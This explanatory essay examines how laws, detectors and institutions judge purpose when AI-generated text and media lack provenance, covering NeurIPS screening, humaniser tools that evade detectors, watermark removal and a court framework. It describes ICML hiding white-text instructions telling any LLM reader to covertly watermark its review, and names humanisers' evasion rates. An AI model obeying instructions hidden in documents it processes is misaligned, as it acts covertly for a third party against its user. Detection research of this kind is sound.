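Suppose each of these laws required the dubbed clip to carry a mark, and it did. In one case, software drops the mark while making the file smaller. In the other, someone uses the same software and settings to keep viewers from learning that the voice is synthetic.

| Rule | Software drops the mark to save data | Somebody drops it to hide the dub |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | No breach by whoever compressed the clip | No breach by that person, though a professional user must still disclose a deep fake |
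| EU Code of Practice | No breach, but the provider should have tested the mark against compression | Breaks the voice tool's terms of use if the mark was metadata and the provider has signed |
| India's IT rules | Possible breach by the platform that allowed it | Possible breach by the platform that allowed it |
| China's labelling measures | No breach without malice | Breach |
| California's platform duties | Breach by a large platform that knew, from 2027 | No breach unless that somebody is a large platform |
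| Section 1202 | No breach unless the company had reason to foresee infringement | Breach only if the mark held copyright information and its removal helped or hid an infringement |

China's ban separates the two cases most clearly, but it depends entirely on intent, which the clip does not record. India's rule is easier to enforce because a regulator can compare the file before and after upload, but it treats a careless platform the same as one that helps launderers. The EU has mostly tried to make marks durable, and if that works, fewer people will have to explain why a mark is missing.

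## Deciding about a person when the file cannot show purpose

Teachers, editors and conference organisers often have to judge what someone intended without a prosecutor's power to search messages and payments. Many start from a detector's score. Turnitin, whose checking software many universities use, tells instructors in *Using the AI Writing Report* not to act against a student on its score alone. The rest of the evidence has to come from outside the text.

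### Drafts, originals and declarations

Karr and colleagues recommend weighing a detector's score together with drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. Revision histories are usually the strongest of these, because they can show a text growing over days, with abandoned paragraphs and changes of mind, which is hard to explain if an LLM wrote it in one go. Turnitin sells an editor called Clarity that lets instructors replay how a student wrote an essay. In August 2026 it added timestamps that show time spent on the task.

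However, a student can create a typing history by retyping an LLM's essay, and an honest author may have no history because she wrote by hand or pasted a finished draft from another program. Replays also intrude heavily on privacy, since they show abandoned ideas, working hours and typing speed, which might reveal a night job or a disability. Karr and colleagues also warn institutions to follow privacy law, such as FERPA in the US and the GDPR in the EU, before sending students' work to outside companies.

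The best evidence about a picture is an earlier copy, such as the one that showed that the fire near Erbil airport had been enlarged. Even that copy could not show that whoever sharpened the picture meant to exaggerate. Honest people often have only a copy that a messaging app recompressed, and handing over an original can expose a location, a bystander or a source.

A declaration that no AI was involved is weak evidence of honesty because a dishonest author can make one as easily as an honest author. If other evidence later proves that the author used AI, the false declaration becomes good evidence that she meant to mislead, though she may not have known that her grammar checker uses an LLM. Declarations intrude little on privacy, but explaining why she needed help may require an author to disclose a disability.

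### How one conference combined the evidence

In June 2026, the NeurIPS conference used most of this evidence to screen 969 position papers, which argue for a view instead of mainly reporting results. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram checked each paper in passages of about 100 words, and the paper's score was the share of passages it flagged (NeurIPS, 2026).

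| Passages flagged | Additional evidence | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected | Rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Request for proof | 123 |

Authors in the last row could appeal with a version history. They had to identify a version from before the AI edits, a version from just after them, and the final paper, and show that the AI had added no new substance. The organisers argued that responsible and irresponsible users of AI often look the same, and that the research community should not bear the burden of telling them apart. That is a fair argument for future years, but their published policy asked authors only to state how they used AI and did not tell them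 to keep versions.

The submission patterns are weaker evidence. *An analysis of AI generated content*, which applied the same detector and thresholds to another set of papers, found that solo-authored papers and papers by repeat first authors tended to score higher. This group tendency is a poor reason to treat one prolific author differently. At NeurIPS, two papers that both scored 85% could have different outcomes because a co-author of one had another paper rejected. Using such patterns also requires linking all of a person's submissions.

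NeurIPS tested Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher. With that many papers, the true false positive rate at that threshold could still be about 2%, although most rejections required a much higher score. The organisers also had an LLM edit passages from ten old papers in ways that the rules clearly allow. Pangram flagged none of them, but with only ten passages per kind of edit, the true error rate could still be one in four.

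These results are compatible with Pangram labelling 3% of polished peer reviews "AI". Saha and colleagues point out that most of their reviews fit into a single passage, whereas a polished paper would be rejected only if Pangram misjudged most of its passages. If errors were independent, a 60-passage paper would have about two errors. But an author's style may cause the same error repeatedly, and the peer-review data cannot show how often.

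### Traces of evasion tools

Because humanisers exist to defeat detectors, a trace of one is the closest thing to evidence of purpose in the text itself. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined output from 19 humanisers and paraphrasers. The worst tools inserted invented citations, question marks in brackets and, in one essay, the name of a programming function. Few people would write such things, so finding them is strong evidence of a bad rewriting tool. The better tools preserved the tone and complexity of the original, so the absence of such errors is no evidence that the author avoided humanisers.

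Changed facts are a subtler trace of a humaniser. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compared AI-written texts with rewrites from 11 commercial humanisers. The humanisers changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one, depending on the tool. Most changes affected quoted phrases. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The paper's program needs the text from before the rewrite, which teachers rarely have, but they can still check a quotation against its source.

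Honest translation can produce the same damage. If a student translates a quotation from an English source into Portuguese for her draft, then has the draft translated into English, the quotation comes back in different words. Looking for these traces intrudes little on privacy because it requires only the essay. Payment records or browsing history would be better evidence that someone used a humaniser, but checking them would be far more intrusive.

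Even proof that someone used a humaniser does not prove that an AI wrote the text, since honest authors may use one because they fear being falsely accused.

### Humanised text as a category of its own

Turnitin tried to separate paraphrased AI text from other AI text for about two years. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, the company's December 2023 update could recognise AI text reworded by a paraphrasing tool, but the report did not label it separately. In July 2024 the company added a category for AI-generated text that an AI had paraphrased. When it began detecting "bypassers", its word for humanisers, in August 2025, it put their output in the "AI-generated only" category, so the report still did not identify text from tools made for evasion.

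In August 2026 Turnitin merged the two categories. According to its *It's live*, the overall score still includes paraphrased and bypassed text, but all the text it counts now has the same highlighting. None of these announcements gives an error rate for the paraphrased category, so instructors could not know how often a purple highlight was wrong. Turnitin's Spanish and Japanese detectors do not include paraphrase or bypasser detection.

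Masrour and colleagues at Pangram also decided against a separate category. They humanised both human and AI texts and kept the original labels, so a human essay still counted as human after a humaniser rewrote it. This trains the detector to ignore the humaniser's changes and identify the text's origin. They trained only on output from the best humanisers, because including all of them made the detector flag too many human texts. The approach protects some honest authors, but the result contains no information about evasion.

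Independent tests of humanised text mostly measure whether detectors still label it as AI, not whether they can recognise humanising. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 92 passages from US federal agencies and on AI versions rewritten by an openly available humaniser. The best detector, a general-purpose model called Jev, had an AUC of 0.86. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 57% of the humanised texts, while the others caught between 5% and 20%. These detection rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set each threshold on the same human texts used in the test. At its ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

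Results also differ widely between humanisers. On a public leaderboard from October 2026, seven commercial detectors gave text from WriteHuman an average 96% probability of being human-written, but gave text from Undetectable AI only 13%. Yet Undetectable AI evaded Pangram and GPTZero almost completely on scientific abstracts.

### A framework for courts

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose a way to reach one legal finding about an image, sound or video file from a signed provenance record, a watermark and a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model made the file. They set detection thresholds to falsely report a mark in one of every 1,000 natural files. Their framework also takes a description of the file's processing as an input, but the theory of operation forensics suggests that this history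 often cannot be recovered.

Each signal gets a score s from 0 to 1 and a weight w, and the combined score is

L = 1 − (1 − w₁s₁)(1 − w₂s₂)(1 − w₃s₃).

For courts, the weights are 0.60 for the record, 0.30 for the watermark and 0.10 for the proof. A file with only a perfect record scores 0.60, and adding a perfect watermark raises the score to 0.72. The framework then converts the score L to L/(1 − L), treats the result as a likelihood ratio and requires a ratio of at least 10 for a court to admit the file.

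With these weights, no file can pass, because even perfect scores on all three signals give L = 0.748 and a ratio of about 3. The paper nevertheless reports that the combined system supports admission after compression and even after regeneration. That result cannot follow from its formula.

The detection rates are more useful. The researchers generated 12,000 items and put them through six processing chains. Their main results cover five chains, which they group as follows:

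| Processing | Signed record | Best single watermark | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| JPEG compression with a 10% crop, or re-encoding like a social platform's | 0% | 86.2% | 92.1% |
| Regeneration by a different model | 0% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Either of two published methods of watermark removal | 0% | 24.3% | 41.3% |

That comparison includes no separate result for the sixth chain, which applies both removal methods. Once the signed record is gone, the combined system depends on the other signals.

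Dividing a detection rate by the false positive rate gives a likelihood ratio. Finding a mark in a compressed file raises the odds that a marking generator made it about 920-fold, and finding one after watermark removal raises them about 410-fold. Not finding a mark is much weaker evidence. It divides the odds by about 13 if the file was only compressed, but by only 1.7 if someone applied a removal method, and a court will often not know which happened.

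These figures need independent confirmation. The paper sets the false positive target on natural media but reports no false positive rate for real files after the same processing. It gives the size of the test set as 2,400 items, but also reports a sample of 2,000 for each of three media types. It lists Sora, Veo 2 and Suno v4 as publicly available models, although their makers offered them as online services, so it is unclear how watermarks were built into their output.

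The framework does not address purpose, even though it calls the compression group "adversarial laundering". A newspaper that crops a photograph and posts it online does much the same thing to the file. Under the paper's model jury instruction, jurors may consider a provenance record, a watermark result and other signs of authenticity. The instruction does not mention that ordinary compression destroys provenance records, so a juror might hold a missing record against an honest witness.

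### Four rules for institutions

An institution can avoid asking about purpose by banning all AI assistance. Saha and colleagues consider this easier to enforce than a rule that permits polishing, particularly when people use humanisers. If "Mixed" results also counted as violations, Pangram would have flagged most of the humanised AI reviews in their test and none written without AI, but it would still have missed about three quarters of the polished reviews. A ban also takes language help away from people writing in a second language, especially those who obey it.

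A policy that allows AI editing but requires process evidence keeps that help available. Supporters can argue, as NeurIPS did, that people who choose to use AI are best placed to document it. The policy can still lead to false accusations against honest authors whom the detector flags and who kept no drafts, and it can miss people with convincing false histories. Checking histories also takes time. According to Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* (2026), 19.4% of US higher education submissions had an AI score above 80%, roughly double the share in the UK and Australia. A high score doesn't establish that AI wrote the work, but at that rate an instructor with 200 students would have about 39 histories to read.

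Organisers can sometimes create better evidence. In 2026 ICML, another machine learning conference, hid instructions in white text in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling any LLM that read a paper to put a covert watermark in its review. The organisers can calculate the chance of an accidental match, which they cannot do for writing style. This method could support a rule that allows polishing, because an LLM given only the reviewer's draft does not receive the instructions. However, a reviewer who asks only for polishing but attaches the paper for context could still fail the check.

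Reporting the degree of AI involvement avoids forcing every text into "human" or "AI". A reader can use a score like the one from EditLens to judge how much AI editing matters for a poem or a laboratory report. If no penalty follows, the score leads to no formal wrong accusations, but people who break the rules also face no consequences. Once a teacher decides that 60% is too much, some students can again be wrongly accused and others missed. More detail can also mean more mistakes. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports Turnitin's estimate that it wrongly flagged about 1% of human documents but about 4% of human sentences, with sentence errors more common in documents that mixed human and AI writing.

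A detector can also abstain when a wrong verdict would do more harm than no verdict. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, trained an image detector on one generator and had it withhold a verdict when several measures of uncertainty were high. On images from generators it had not seen, it withheld about 70% of its wrong verdicts but still gave the rest. It also withheld some correct verdicts on images from newer generators. The real images came mostly from an older academic collection, so the test does not show how often the detector would abstain on phone photographs.

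Since July 2024, Turnitin has abstained in a simpler way, by replacing scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false positives are more common in that range. An instructor who does not know the reason may still read the asterisk as a hint of guilt.

### A flagged essay that began in Portuguese

Suppose a student writes an essay in Portuguese over two weeks, has an LLM translate it into English and corrects a few sentences. Her university's detector reports 85% AI. The English file's history shows that the whole text was pasted in at once. A classmate asks an LLM to write his essay in Portuguese, then translates it with the same LLM she used. His English file has the same history and could get the same score.

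Under a full ban, the detector's verdict is correct for both students. One student's Portuguese drafts are her best evidence that the ideas are hers, but if she produces them, she also proves that she used an LLM to translate them.

If the university allows translation and asks for process evidence, her drafts can clear her, as long as she kept them and someone can read Portuguese. The NeurIPS organisers listed translation as "borderline permissible", and their appeal procedure would suit her case because she has a complete version from before she used the LLM. The teacher would need to check the history of the Portuguese file, since the history of the English one shows only the pasted text.

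A report on the degree of AI involvement would give both students high scores. "Translated by AI from the student's own draft" would describe her work better, but only she can supply that description. If the detector abstains, neither student faces an accusation based on the score, but the teacher learns nothing.

To compare the errors, suppose that 1,000 students have their essays translated. Of these, 900 wrote their own and 100 had an LLM write them. The detector flags 4% of the students' own essays, which is near the top of the range that Saha and colleagues found for translated reviews, and 40% of the LLM-written ones. It therefore flags 36 honest students and 40 dishonest ones. Suppose also that 80% of the honest students and 10% of the dishonest ones can show convincing drafts, and that a detector that can abstain withholds half of its flags in each group. All these numbers except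 the 4% are invented.

| Rule | Students punished for essays they wrote | LLM-written essays that go unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all AI assistance | 36 | 60 |
| Translation allowed, drafts required | 7 | 64 |
| Degree of AI involvement reported, no penalty | 0 | 100 |
| Ban, with a detector that abstains | 18 | 80 |

Requiring drafts works best here because it is the only rule that adds evidence that differs between the two groups. Abstaining halves the wrong punishments but also halves the correct ones, because the detector cannot separate the two groups when it withholds a verdict. Another drawback of the ban, which the table leaves out, is that 864 other honest students broke it by translating their essays and nobody noticed.

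The seven honest students without drafts would need another way to defend themselves. A conversation about the essay could help, since someone who spent two weeks on an argument can usually explain why she dropped an earlier version of it. But nervous students may do badly, and a dishonest one can study the essay beforehand. Holding the conversation in Portuguese would at least keep it from becoming a test of her English.
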